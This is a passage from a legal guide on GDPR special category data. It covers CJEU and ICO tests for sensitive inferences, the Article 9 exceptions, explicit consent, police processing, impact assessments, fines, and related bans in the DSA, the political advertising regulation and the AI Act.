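Protecting people from sensitive inferences makes sense even when the inferences are false, because a man whose employer wrongly believes he is gay can lose his job just as easily as one whose employer is right. A rule that protected only correct inferences would also force him to disclose his orientation in order to complain.

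The Court disregards intention for a similar reason. The Lithuanian Commission wanted to prevent corruption and had no interest in anyone's sexual orientation, but it was publishing on the open internet, where any reader could infer someone's orientation regardless of the Commission's motives.

### The British regulator's approach

The United Kingdom kept the text of the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU, including the list of special categories. *Lawful processing conditions and special category data in the CJEU* (Panopticon, 2022) describes the Lithuanian ruling as case law "of a post-Brexit variety". UK courts may take such rulings into account but do not have to follow them. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has taken its own approach to inferences.

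The ICO's *What is special category data?* starts with information that clearly reveals a listed fact. Its example, a statement that Mr X is married to Mr Y, is close to the facts of the Lithuanian case and leads to the same result. Where someone could only infer the fact, the ICO asks whether the controller intends to make an inference linked to a special category, or to treat someone differently on the basis of such an inference. If so, the controller is processing special category data, however confident it is in the inference. If not, Article 9 does not apply.

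In one example from the guidance, a person posts on a social network that she is at a place of worship. The ICO considers the post by itself unlikely to be special category data, but it becomes so if the platform infers her religion from it or targets advertising at her on that basis. Similarly, a company needs no Article 9 condition just to keep surnames in a customer database, even though many surnames suggest an ethnic origin.

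The ICO used to have a different test. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO publishes new guidance on special category data*, a law firm's summary of the earlier version, reports that an inference counted if the controller could make it with "a reasonable degree of certainty", but not if it was just an "educated guess". The same summary predicted that companies would struggle to find the border between the two. In April 2024 the ICO removed certainty from its test, while maintaining that its underlying policy was unchanged. It placed its guidance under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, as a notice on the ICO's *Special category data* recorded. But in March 2026 the regulator repeated the intention test in draft guidance on automated decisions, *When can we use special category data in our ADM?*

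The main argument for the British approach is that companies can apply it, because they know what they intend to do with a customer file but cannot list everything a stranger might deduce from it. It also keeps Article 9 from covering ordinary business records. If a surname that suggests an ethnic origin were always special category data, a plumber would need explicit consent or a special law to keep a list of clients. The GDPR takes a similar approach to photographs, which recital 51 does not treat as sensitive in every case. In the EU, the Court's approach has enough critics that a draft amendment to the GDPR would have overturned these rulings.

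The ICO's test of intention offers little protection against anyone except the controller. A company that collects revealing data with no plan to use them can lose them to a hacker, sell them or later decide to use them. The ICO partly recognises this by telling organisations to consider fairness where other people could infer something sensitive, but that duty is much weaker than a ban with listed exceptions. The ICO's own examples are also hard to explain by intention alone. It accepts that a list of someone's osteopath appointments can be health data, without asking what the clinic intends to do with the list.

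The wording of Article 9(1) supports the Court's test, because it makes purpose a condition for biometric data but not for data revealing beliefs or concerning health. The plumber's client list is still a problem for that test, and the Court has not yet resolved it. Until it does, a business with customers in both the EU and the UK should use the Court's test for its EU customers, because handling a record that counts as ordinary data under the ICO's test can still breach EU law.

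### How probable, and to whom

The Court has not settled how strong an inference must be for ordinary data to count as sensitive. A spouse's first name usually makes a conclusion about sexual orientation close to certain. The name of a banned substance is generally not enough to support a conclusion about health. Surnames, halal meals and visits to a political party's website fall between these two examples, and the Court has not ruled directly on them.

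The Irish law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, in its note *Prescription medicines and the GDPR*, reads *Lindenapotheke* as requiring "a link of sufficient certainty" between the information and an individual. This sounds stricter than the judgment, in which the Court asked for only "a certain degree of probability". But the Court's phrase is vague and applied only to the question of who would take the medicine, so it does not settle whether a 30 per cent chance that a customer is ill would be enough.

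It is also unclear whose knowledge counts. In the Lithuanian case the data went to the general public, so the Court considered every possible reader. In the *Meta* case it looked at what the operator could learn by linking website visits to Facebook accounts. In the doping case it referred to "other information" about the athlete without saying who must have it. A coach who knows a runner has asthma will interpret the name of an asthma drug in a press release very differently than a stranger would.

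In paragraph 68, the Court presented the notice as revealing because the athlete takes the substance for a real medical condition. But readers will not usually know why he took it, and the notice need not include the reason. If only readers' knowledge mattered, his actual reason should make no difference. It is also hard to see why the condition has to be real, since the Court had held earlier that a wrong inference counts as much as a correct one.

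One solution would be to borrow the rule for deciding whether a person is identifiable. Under recital 26 of the GDPR, controllers must consider all the means that they or another person are reasonably likely to use to identify someone. Applied to inferences, this would include what the controller holds, what its recipients probably know and what anyone can easily look up, but not the remote possibility that a stranger has the missing information. The Court quoted the recital in the Lithuanian judgment as part of the legal background, but it has not applied it to sensitive deductions. For now, a controller can reasonably ask what it, and everyone to whom it gives the data, could deduce. Data on a public website are much more likely to reveal a sensitive fact under this approach than data in a locked file.

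### A supermarket order

Suppose a customer orders apples, pasta, coffee and one loaf of gluten-free bread from an online supermarket for home delivery. The supermarket stores the order under her name and address. People with coeliac disease have to avoid gluten, a protein in wheat and some other grains, because it damages their gut.

The order contains no explicit health information, so the supermarket moves to the second step. It can combine the loaf with the rest of the basket and with the common knowledge that coeliac patients need gluten-free bread. The pasta, if it is made from wheat, suggests that not everyone in the house avoids gluten. A reader might still guess that somebody there is ill, but many people buy gluten-free bread because they prefer it or are expecting a guest, and the bread is food with no therapeutic purpose, unlike the medicines in *Lindenapotheke*. The third step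 therefore probably reveals no health fact, and the fourth does not apply. The single order is most likely ordinary personal data, and the supermarket can rely on its contract with the customer to process it.

The conclusion is less safe for a customer account that shows two years of weekly orders without any product containing gluten. Each order on its own reveals no more than the first, but the pattern makes it much more likely that someone in the household is ill. If the supermarket tags the customer as "probably coeliac" so that it can send her offers, the tag itself is a statement about her health. It is special category data under both the Court's test and the ICO's, even if she merely dislikes wheat.

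Suppose that the same customer places the same order but enters her membership number from a coeliac society to get a discount. The number alone suggests that she has the disease, since most members do, although some are parents or partners of patients. The bread makes this more likely still. Comparing the number with the order now leads to a health fact about her with at least "a certain degree of probability". If she joined for her young son, whose name appears on the account, the fact concerns him, and the result is the same.

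The supermarket cannot defend itself by saying that it only wanted to calculate a discount or that it never looked at the bread. It needs an Article 9 exception, most realistically the customer's explicit consent, before it stores the membership number with her order. The ICO would probably reach the same result, either because the membership clearly reveals something about her health or because the supermarket gives her a different price based on it.

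The design of the order form determines how much of the data needs the exception. If the number arrives in its own field, the supermarket can check it, apply the discount and delete it, and needs the exception only for the number and only while using it. If the form sends everything as one block that the supermarket cannot separate on arrival, the rule on mixed datasets applies, and the supermarket needs the exception even to process the order for apples.

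## Finding an exception that permits the processing

Processing special category data requires both a lawful basis under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9. Recital 51 supports this rule, but recitals are not legally binding, and it was possible to argue that a controller who met one of the stricter Article 9 exceptions did not also need an Article 6 basis.

The Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023 in *ZQ*, a German dispute about a medical report. It held that processing under the health care exception is lawful only if it also satisfies at least one of the six bases in Article 6(1). According to the Swiss data protection site datenrecht.ch, the Court did not state this in general terms, but its reasoning can only mean that every Article 9 exception also requires a basis in Article 6(1).

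The basis and the exception need not be of the same kind, but both must cover the same purpose. A parish that posts a newsletter to its members can rely on its legitimate interests under Article 6 and on the exception for religious bodies under Article 9. If it later wants to give its address list to a company that organises pilgrimages, it needs a basis and an exception for that as well.

### What the second list leaves out

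Article 9 has no exception for processing that is necessary to perform a contract. A firm that makes ski goggles with corrective lenses, for example, needs the customer's prescription to grind the lenses, so Article 6(1)(b) covers the order. But the prescription is health data, so the firm also has to ask for explicit consent. If a contract were enough, an insurer could design a policy around its customers' medical histories and then argue that it needed those histories to provide the policy.

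The lack of a legitimate interests exception causes more trouble in practice. An insurer that suspects a claimant of inventing a back injury has a good reason to investigate, but that does not entitle it to read his medical file. It has to show that it needs the file to defend against his claim, or rely on a national law that lets insurers use health data.

The GDPR also has no exception for sensitive data that a controller collects by accident. The Digital Omnibus, still under negotiation in December 2026, would add exceptions for AI development and some biometric checks.

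### Explicit consent

Ordinary consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must express it by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Ticking an empty box counts as such an action, but staying silent or leaving a pre-ticked box unchanged does not. Explicit consent must meet the same conditions and be given in an express statement. A customer who types her prescription into an order form has acted clearly, but she has not stated that she agrees to what the firm will do with it.

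The customer can state her consent on paper, in an electronic form, by email or with an electronic signature. She can also do so by telephone, if the firm explains the choice and asks her to confirm it, for instance by pressing a key. European regulators accept a box marked "Yes" beside a statement that she consents to the processing, but not beside a statement that she understands it will happen. For a medical record, they suggest two steps: the patient replies "I agree" to an email and then confirms through a link or a code sent to her phone.

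The controller has to prove that consent was valid (Article 7(1)). A website should therefore record when the person agreed and what text was on the screen. A description of how its consent form usually works is not enough.

Consent is free only if the person can refuse without suffering for it. Under Recital 43, consent is unlikely to be valid where there is a clear imbalance of power, especially if the controller is a public authority. Regulators take a similar view of employers, because few employees will refuse a request from someone who can dismiss them. Employees can still give valid consent in exceptional cases. For example, if a film crew records part of an office, employees can freely agree to appear as long as anyone who declines can work at an equivalent desk elsewhere.

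A company must also not make a service depend on consent to processing that the service does not need. Regulators are more lenient when the service does need the data. In one of their examples, an airline asks a disabled passenger about her condition so that it can help her board. They consider her consent valid because she can also book the flight without help. That reason is weak for a passenger who cannot board alone. A better reason is that the airline asks only for the data it needs to provide the help she requested.

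A person may withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting (Article 7(3)). The controller's earlier processing remains lawful, but it must stop using the data and erase them unless it has another legal ground for keeping them. Recital 65 lists some possible grounds, such as a legal obligation or the defence of legal claims. For sensitive data, an Article 9 exception must also apply. The goggles firm could keep a customer's prescription while she is disputing whether the lenses were right, but not just in case she orders again.

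A controller that would process the data whatever the answer should not ask for consent, because doing so misleads people into thinking they have a choice. Consent suits optional services but is a poor basis for records that an organisation must keep.

### Data that a person has made public

Under Article 9(2)(e), the ban does not apply to data that the data subject has "manifestly made public". The person must have intended, explicitly and by a clear affirmative action, to make the data accessible to the general public, as the Court of Justice explained in *Case C-252/21*, its 2023 judgment on data Meta collected from other companies' websites.

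The Court held that merely visiting a site connected with a listed category does not make anything public. According to *CJEU Case C-252/21*, a case summary from the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), what a user enters there or discloses by clicking a "Like" or "Share" button is public only if she has explicitly chosen beforehand, with full knowledge of the facts, to make it accessible to an unlimited number of people. She may do this through her privacy settings. If the site has no such settings, it must tell her before she clicks that anyone with access to the site can see the result, and she must explicitly agree.

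Two people who "like" the same party's page may therefore have different protection. A user makes her political opinion public if she has deliberately opened her activity to everyone, but not if her settings limit it to friends. The Court did not discuss a user who never changed the company's default setting of "public", but it is hard to see how she could have made an explicit choice.

In the next case, Maximilian Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, mentioned his homosexuality at a public panel discussion in Vienna on 12 February 2019, while criticising how Facebook processed personal data, including his own. The European Commission's office in Austria had invited him. Members of the public could get tickets, and the event was streamed live and later made available as a podcast and on the Commission's YouTube channel. Schrems had never mentioned his sexual orientation on his Facebook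 profile, but Meta knew about his visits to other websites, some of them aimed at gay readers, and he received advertising directed at a gay audience.

Schrems sued, and Austria's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether his remark allowed Meta to process data about his sexual orientation for advertising. In *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024), the Court answered that the remark did not permit a social network operator to process other data about his sexual orientation, such as data from partner websites and apps, to show him personalised advertising.

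The Court gave two reasons. First, Article 9(2)(e) is an exception, so courts must interpret it narrowly, and one public statement cannot remove protection from everything connected with a person's sexual orientation. Second, talking about it in public is not the same as consenting to let a platform process other data about it. Commenting on the case, datenrecht.ch criticises the first reason, arguing that lawyers should interpret exceptions by the usual methods. Accepting this objection would probably not have changed the result, because the exception covers only data that someone has made public, and Schrems had made one statement public, not his browsing history.

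The Court did not decide whether Schrems had made his sexual orientation manifestly public. It thought this "cannot be ruled out", even though he spoke only to criticise Facebook, and left the Austrian court to check. If he had, Meta could process the statement itself in compliance with the rest of the GDPR, according to the Court's press release, *An online social network such as Facebook cannot use all* (2024). Meta would still need a legal basis under Article 6. The same judgment forbids a platform from combining and analysing all the data it holds on someone for targeted advertising without limiting the period or type of data.

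The ruling is also useful outside advertising. A councillor who stands for the Greens has made her party affiliation public, so a newspaper needs no other exception to report it. Her donations to a religious charity and the political websites she reads remain protected.

### The exceptions based on necessity

The other eight exceptions do not depend on what a person has agreed to or published. All except the one for associations require the processing to be necessary for a listed purpose. Bird & Bird's *Sensitive data and lawful processing*, a guide to the GDPR, notes that the full list of exceptions is broadly the same as in the 1995 Directive, with wider exceptions for health care. The table shows which of the eight need support from another law.

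| Article 9(2) | Purpose | Supporting law |
|---|---|---|
| (b) | Duties and rights under employment, social security and social protection law | EU or national law, or a collective agreement under national law |
| (c) | Protecting the life of someone when the data subject cannot consent | None |
| (d) | Activities of political, philosophical, religious and trade union bodies | None |
| (f) | Legal claims and the work of courts | None |
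| (g) | Substantial public interest | EU or national law |
| (h) | Health and social care, occupational medicine, fitness for work | EU or national law, or a contract with a health professional |
| (i) | Public health | EU or national law |
| (j) | Archives in the public interest, research, statistics | EU or national law |

**Employment and social security.** An employer can use this exception to calculate sick pay or adapt a workplace for a disabled employee, if the law requires or entitles it to do so and provides safeguards. It cannot rely on the exception just because it thinks a record would be useful. It also cannot negotiate a lower standard. In *MK v K GmbH*, a German dispute about staff data in new personnel software, the Court of Justice ruled in December 2024 that collective agreements on employee data must comply with Articles 5, 6 and 9 of the GDPR, and that courts may fully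 review whether they do.

The **vital interests** exception allows a hospital to look up the blood group of an unconscious accident victim. It applies only if the data subject is physically or legally unable to consent, so doctors cannot use it to obtain the records of a conscious, competent patient who refuses. The matching basis in Article 6 does not have this condition.

**Associations and churches.** A non-profit body with a political, philosophical, religious or trade union aim, such as a union or church, may process data about its members, former members and people in regular contact with it, but it may not share the data outside the organisation without their consent. The coeliac society whose members receive a supermarket discount has none of these aims, so it probably needs explicit consent to keep its membership list.

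**Legal claims.** Special category data may be processed when necessary for a legal claim, including, under recital 52, in disputes outside court. A surgeon accused of negligence can use the patient's file in her defence. An employer defending a dismissal for false sick notes may use those notes, but probably not ten years of medical correspondence.

**Substantial public interest.** A company can use this exception only if a law provides for it; benefiting society is not enough. The law must be proportionate, respect the essence of data protection and contain specific safeguards. Under recital 56, such a law may let political parties compile data on people's political opinions during elections. Dutch law uses the exception to permit biometric identification where it is necessary for authentication or security. Recital 55 also treats processing by public authorities for officially recognised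 churches as a matter of public interest, which helps explain how the state can collect a church tax.

The health care exception covers diagnosis, treatment, occupational medicine and the assessment of an employee's fitness for work. The data must be handled by a professional bound by secrecy, someone working under that professional's responsibility, or another person with a similar duty of secrecy.

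*ZQ* concerned the use of this exception by a medical service that assessed one of its own employees. The service, a public body in North Rhine, Germany, checks for health insurance funds whether insured people are unfit for work. It drew up a report on an employee in its IT department, using information from his doctor. After the doctor told him about the report, he asked an IT colleague to photograph it. He then claimed damages, arguing that a different medical service should have assessed him and that the archive was not secure enough. Two courts in Düsseldorf dismissed the claim, and the Federal Labour Court then referred questions to the Court of Justice.

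The Court of Justice found that the health care exception can apply when a medical service assesses its own employee, provided that it acts as a medical service and not as his employer. The GDPR does not require a neutral third party to carry out the assessment. The exception itself also does not require the service to prevent all the employee's colleagues from seeing his file. National law may require this, however, and the German court had to check whether the general duty of security did too. In June 2024, the Federal Labour Court ruled in the same case that a task assigned by national law is sufficient authority for such processing (Fingerle, *Labor Law*).

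**Public health.** Authorities use this exception to trace infections and monitor the safety of medicines and medical devices. Recital 54 defines public health broadly, including causes of death and the cost of health care. It also states that such processing should not lead to employers, insurers or banks using the data for other purposes.

**Research and archives.** Under recital 159, scientific research has a broad meaning that includes privately funded work, so a drug company can qualify. But the company needs an EU or national law that permits the research. Without one, it has to ask participants for explicit consent. Under recital 156 it must also consider whether it could do the research with data that no longer identify anyone.

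### How national laws differ

The exceptions that rely on national law give different results in different countries. Article 9(4) also lets member states keep or add conditions for genetic, biometric and health data, even where an exception applies, but not for data on religion or political opinions.

A hospital that wants to study old patient records will find very different rules in Germany and Ireland. Section 27 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act allows research with special category data without consent if the processing is necessary and the researcher's interests substantially outweigh the patient's. The researcher initially makes that assessment. Ireland's Health Research Regulations of 2018 generally require explicit consent. To proceed without it, a researcher usually has to persuade a committee that the public interest in the study significantly outweighs the public interest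 in asking patients for consent.

German law is stricter about genetic data at work. Under section 19 of the Genetic Diagnosis Act, an employer may not request a genetic test, and may not accept or use the results of an earlier one. This applies even if an applicant volunteers a reassuring result and consents to its use. The rule also protects other applicants, since an employer might draw conclusions about those who stay silent.

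Under Recital 53, national conditions should not hamper the free flow of data within the Union when they apply to cross-border processing. A study with hospitals in both countries still has to satisfy both sets of rules, and many researchers will ask all participants for explicit consent because it is the simplest common solution.

### The stricter test for the police

Article 10 of Directive 2016/680, the separate law for the police, allows processing of the same categories "only where strictly necessary", with safeguards, and only if a law authorises it, someone's vital interests require it, or the person has manifestly made the data public. Consent is not one of these grounds, because few suspects could freely refuse a police officer.

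Bulgaria's police created a record, with photographs, fingerprints and a DNA profile, for everyone accused of an intentional offence that the state prosecutes. Almost all offences in the Bulgarian criminal code fit this description. In March 2021 a woman known as V.S. faced charges of taking part in an organisation set up to evade value added tax. She refused to give her data, and the police asked a court for permission to compel her. They sent the judges only the order accusing her and the form on which she had refused.

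In *Ministerstvo na vatreshnite raboti* (2023), the Court of Justice ruled that such systematic collection is in principle contrary to Article 10. The police must verify and demonstrate that collecting the data is strictly necessary for specific objectives, and that less intrusive measures would not achieve them. The seriousness of the offence matters, and ordinary identity details may be enough.

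The Bulgarian court then asked whether it could remedy the flaw in the law by obtaining the full case file and assessing strict necessity itself. In its second judgment, *Ministerstvo na vatreshnite raboti* (2024), the Court held that it could not, because the police must make that assessment and a judge's later review cannot replace it. The Court also noted that if an accused person agrees to give fingerprints and DNA, the police need no court order, so no judge would examine whether the police needed the data.

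The standard also limits how long the police may keep such data. In *Case C-118/22*, decided in January 2024, the Bulgarian police intended to keep a convicted person's record until the person's death, even though the person had since been legally rehabilitated. The Court held that a state may not allow this without requiring the police to review periodically whether they still need the data, and without giving the person a right to erasure once they do not.

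Under the GDPR, by contrast, most of the exceptions require processing to be "necessary", not "strictly necessary". The difference is smaller than it looks, since the Court also interprets the GDPR's exceptions narrowly and a law under the substantial public interest exception must be proportionate. But the Bulgarian cases show that a law ordering the police to collect sensitive data is not enough, and that officers also have to justify collecting it from the particular person.

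### One employer and three kinds of health data

A haulage company wants to record sickness absence, test its drivers for drugs and offer all staff a wellness app that counts steps and tracks sleep. It would like everyone to sign one consent form for all three, but consent would probably be invalid for the first two, and the form would be too broad for the third.

The company must know who is off sick in order to pay wages and sick pay. Its Article 6 basis is a legal obligation or the employment contract, and its Article 9 exception is the one for employment law. Employers throughout the EU have similar duties to keep staff records, and *Processing of Health Data of your Employees* (Bugeja, 2024) explains them from the perspective of Maltese law. The exception covers only what the duty requires. If the law requires the dates of absence and a doctor's certificate that the employee is unfit,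 the company may record those, but it has no ground for adding the diagnosis. Consent would be the wrong choice, because the company would have to delete an employee who withdrew it from the sick pay records.

Drug tests are harder, but the company should treat the results as health data. It would be risky to rely on the July 2026 doping judgment, under which the name of a substance in an athlete's body does not usually reveal anything about health. The company's test is meant to show whether a driver is fit to drive, the result may reveal a prescribed painkiller or an addiction, and the company can compare it with the driver's sickness record.

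Legitimate interests in road safety could serve as the Article 6 basis, but not as an Article 9 exception. The company needs a national employment or safety law that authorises the tests, or it can have an occupational doctor do them under the health care exception, if national law or a contract with the doctor provides for it. The doctor would keep the laboratory results and tell the company only whether the driver is fit for duty. The personnel department could not do the testing under this exception, because the medical service in *ZQ* could rely on it only in its medical role. If national law permits neither route, the company may not test, and a driver's signed consent will rarely help because he knows that refusing could have consequences.

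No law requires the wellness app, so the exceptions for employment law and health care are unlikely to cover it. Explicit consent is the only realistic choice, and it can be valid here. Employees must be able to ignore the app without any consequence, so the company cannot offer a bonus large enough to pressure those who would rather not share their sleep patterns. The company should also ask for consent separately for each use, so that an employee can count steps without sending sleep data to the provider.

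It would be safer still if the company received no individual data. Even an average can reveal one person's data. In a team of three, a manager who knows that two people sleep well can tell from the team's average whether the third does too. When an employee leaves the programme, the provider has to stop processing her data and delete her history, and she should be able to arrange this in the app as easily as she joined.

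## Meeting the extra duties and bans

A controller that has a lawful basis and an Article 9 exception may process special category data, but several stricter rules then apply. Some are GDPR duties, such as assessing the risks in writing before starting. Others are bans in newer laws on advertising and artificial intelligence, and these apply even when the person whose data it is has given explicit consent.

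### Assessing the risks beforehand

Under Article 35 of the GDPR, a controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. With ordinary data, the controller usually has to judge whether the risk is high. Under Article 35(3)(b), large-scale processing of special category data or data on criminal convictions always requires an assessment.

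The GDPR gives no figure for "large scale". Regulators consider the number of people affected, the amount of data, and the duration and geographic extent of the processing. Under recital 91, a single doctor or lawyer who handles the data of her own patients or clients is not working on a large scale. Thomas Helbing's *Necessity of a data protection impact assessment* notes that this relief does not extend to hospitals or large law firms. A practice with three doctors falls in between and would be wise to do a data protection impact assessment. Small projects may also need one under the general test of high risk. For example, an employer that wants to scan the fingerprints of thirty workers may need one because the workers can hardly refuse.

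The assessment must describe the processing and its purposes, examine whether it is necessary and proportionate, set out the risks to the people concerned and explain how the controller will deal with them. If a high risk remains, the controller has to consult the data protection authority before starting the processing (Article 36). The authority then has eight weeks to give advice, and may take six more in complex cases.

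Explicit consent does not replace the assessment. For example, Spain's airport operator, Aena, tested facial recognition at several airports so that passengers could board without showing documents. In November 2025 the Spanish data protection authority fined Aena €10,043,002 because it had no valid prior assessment of whether the system was necessary, suitable and proportionate, according to Majorca Daily Bulletin's *Data Protection Agency fines Spain airport authority €10 million* (2025). The GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a database of fines, lists Article 35 as the only provision cited.

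According to TodoAlicante (2025), Aena replied that passengers had given informed and voluntary consent and that it had followed the rules on storing and deleting their data. It also said that no data had leaked and that it would challenge the fine in court. Aena called the case an "alleged breach of a formal obligation", according to the Catalan newspaper Ara.

That description understates the assessment's purpose. Consent shows that participating passengers accepted the system, but not that an airport needs facial templates to do what a boarding pass already does. Only the assessment obliges the operator to compare facial templates with boarding passes before it builds anything. Aena has a better argument about the size of the fine, since nobody has reported any harm to a passenger. According to the law firm CMS, it is the largest GDPR fine in Spain to date, slightly above Google's €10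 million fine for breaching Article 6 and the right to erasure.

### Data protection officers

A data protection officer advises an organisation on the GDPR, monitors whether it complies and deals with the supervisory authority. The officer may be an employee or an outside contractor, and reports to the highest level of management. Managers may not tell the officer how to do this work or dismiss them for doing it.

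Public authorities need a data protection officer whatever data they hold, except for courts acting in their judicial role. A private company needs one if its core activities involve regular and systematic monitoring of people on a large scale. Under Article 37(1)(c), it also needs one if its core activities consist of processing special category data, or data on convictions, on a large scale. The same rule applies to processors, so a firm that hosts medical records for fifty hospitals needs its own officer.

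An organisation's "core" activities exclude supporting work. A hospital cannot treat patients without their records, so processing health data is part of its core activities. A supermarket chain may hold sick notes for 20,000 employees, but it does so to run its payroll, which only supports its business of selling groceries. It does not have to appoint a data protection officer because of the sick notes alone, although it might if it runs a loyalty scheme that tracks its customers.

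### Records for small firms

Article 30 requires controllers to keep a record of their processing, including its purposes, the kinds of data and people involved, the recipients and, where possible, the deletion dates and security measures. Organisations with fewer than 250 employees are exempt unless the processing is likely to pose a risk, is more than occasional or includes special category data or data on convictions. Few small firms can make much use of this exemption. A bakery with twelve employees, for example, has to record how it handles their sick notes, and also how it pays them, because paying wages every month is not occasional.

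The EU is about to change this rule through Omnibus IV, a package for smaller companies that is separate from the Digital Omnibus. The Commission originally proposed raising the limit to 750 employees, according to the EDPB. Under the compromise in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus IV* (2026), the limit would be 1,000, and a firm below it would have to record only activities likely to result in a high risk. It would still always have to record a core activity that requires a data protection officer, and public authorities would not benefit. Parliament adopted the package in late November 2026, but the Council must still formally adopt it, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Plenary round-up* (2026). Until the new text takes effect, the limit of 250 applies.

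Special category data would then no longer end the exemption automatically. According to the recitals, processing them to meet duties under employment and social security law does not always pose a high risk, so the bakery could stop recording its sick notes. It would still have to decide which of its activities are risky, which is hard without some kind of list. The change will probably save small firms less work than they might expect from the higher limit.

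### Using the data for a new purpose

If a controller wants to use personal data for a new purpose that neither the person's consent nor a law covers, Article 6(4) requires it to check whether that purpose is compatible with the original one. It must consider how closely the purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, the possible consequences for people and safeguards such as encryption. Under point (c) it must also consider the nature of the data, in particular whether they belong to a special category.

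A new use of personal data is less likely to be compatible with the original purpose if the data is sensitive, but sensitivity does not rule it out. A dental practice that collected addresses to send bills may use them to tell patients that it is moving. Using treatment records to find good candidates for cosmetic surgery is much less likely to be compatible, because patients do not expect it. Even if that use were compatible, the practice would still need an Article 9 exception for it, which in practice means asking the patients for consent.

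### Decisions without a human

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan. With ordinary data, such decisions are lawful if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A car insurer can therefore set a premium automatically from the driver's age, car and address if it can show that it needs to automate the decision. The driver can ask for a human to review the result.

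Article 22(4) of the GDPR further restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects when they use special category data. They are allowed only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and in both cases the controller must have suitable safeguards. Only two of the ten Article 9 exceptions therefore apply. A hospital can store and analyse a patient's scans under the health care exception, but that exception does not allow software to refuse her an operation without a doctor's decision.

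A life insurer that wants to reject applicants automatically because of their medical history must ask for their explicit consent, because needing the decision for the contract is not enough. The safest way to ensure that consent is freely given is to offer applicants an assessment by a human underwriter on the same terms.

The insurer cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. In December 2023, the Court of Justice held that a German credit agency's automated score counted as a decision itself if the lender that received it relied heavily on it. If an employee properly assesses the case, Article 22(4) no longer applies, but the insurer still needs an Article 9 exception.

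### Security, data breaches and fines

Article 32 requires security measures appropriate to the risk. It does not mention special categories, but recital 75 lists the processing of sensitive data as one source of risk. A shared password that might be a minor fault at a bookshop would therefore be hard for a clinic to defend.

The controller must notify the authority of a breach within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is likely to be high. The EDPB's guidelines advise controllers to assume that harm is likely when a breach involves special category data. The bookshop may only have to notify the authority if it loses a list of names and postal addresses, but the clinic would almost certainly have to write to its patients if it lost a similar list. The controller does not have to tell the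 people affected if whoever obtains the data cannot read them, for example because the controller encrypted them and kept the key safe. Theft of ordinary data, such as card numbers, can also pose a high risk.

The Digital Omnibus would limit the duty to notify the authority to breaches that are likely to pose a high risk, and would extend the deadline to 96 hours. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* reports that the EDPB and the EU institutions' data protection supervisor supported both changes in February 2026. If the legislature adopts them, the sensitivity of the data will more often determine whether the authority learns of a breach. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position in October, so this part of the law has not changed yet.

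The maximum fine is the same whether or not the data are sensitive. Processing special category data without an Article 9 exception can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and so can processing an email address without a lawful basis under Article 6. Sensitivity can still increase the actual fine, because authorities must take the categories of data into account when they set the amount (Article 83(2)(g)).

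Fines for breaching the duties on impact assessments, data protection officers, records, security and notification have a lower maximum of €10 million or 2 per cent of turnover, whichever is greater. Aena's fine could slightly exceed €10 million only because 2 per cent of its turnover is much more than that. Breaches of Article 22 fall under the higher maximum.

### Bans in other laws

Three newer EU laws use all or part of the Article 9 list to define what companies may not do, even with consent.

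**Advertising on online platforms.** Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act (Regulation 2022/2065) bans online platforms from showing people advertisements based on profiling that uses special category data. Profiling means automated processing that evaluates a person, for instance by predicting her interests. Under the GDPR alone, a social network could ask a user for explicit consent to advertising that reflects her religion. Since February 2024, it may not show her such advertising even with her consent.

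The ban covers only platforms, meaning services that store what users provide and make it public, such as social networks and marketplaces. An online pharmacy that sells only its own products is not a platform. Micro and small enterprises, which have fewer than 50 employees and a modest turnover or balance sheet, are also exempt. A platform may still place an advertisement for a Catholic charity beside an article about the Pope, because it chooses the advertisement based on the page, not the reader.

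Some users would like advertising that reflects their faith or sexual orientation, and the ban takes that choice away from them. The legislature justifies this in the recitals partly by the harm that manipulative targeting can do to whole groups and to society. One user cannot accept that harm on behalf of everyone else. The ban is also easier to justify because people click through consent requests with little thought. It is less clear whether a platform may use an interest that a user has picked from a list, since the platform could argue that it is following her instructions and not evaluating her.

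**Online political advertising.** Article 18 of Regulation 2024/900, which has applied since October 2025, sets stricter rules. Anyone who uses personal data to target political advertisements online, or to decide who sees them, must have collected the data directly from the person concerned. That person must also have given separate explicit consent to its use for political advertising. These conditions apply even to ordinary data such as age or postcode. Profiling with special category data is forbidden even with consent, so a party cannot pay to reach people whom a platform has classed as conservative. Parties may still send newsletters to their members and subscribers. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertising in the EU when the rules took effect, so the ban now has little effect on the largest platforms.

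**Biometric categorisation.** Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act bans systems that use people's biometric data to sort them individually by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. For example, it bans a camera system that guesses from shoppers' faces whether they are Muslim. The ban has applied since February 2025, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. Consent cannot lift this ban either, so a company may not put an app on the market that guesses a user's sexual orientation from her own portrait, even if she wants to use it.

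The AI Act's list leaves out ethnic origin, health and genetic data, which Article 9 includes. This ban therefore does not cover software that looks for signs of Parkinson's disease in a person's voice, although such software processes health data and needs an Article 9 exception. The ban also does not cover sorting people by age or sex. It exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, such as sorting images by skin colour, and some categorisation by the police.

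### Ordinary and special category data compared

| | Ordinary personal data | Special category data |
|---|---|---|
| Legal ground | Lawful basis under Article 6 | Lawful basis and an Article 9 exception |
| Impact assessment | If a high risk is likely | Always on a large scale; otherwise if a high risk is likely |
| Data protection officer in a private firm | If a core activity is large-scale, regular and systematic monitoring | Also if a core activity is large-scale processing of such data |
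| Records in firms with under 250 staff (current rule) | Only if processing is risky or more than occasional | Always |
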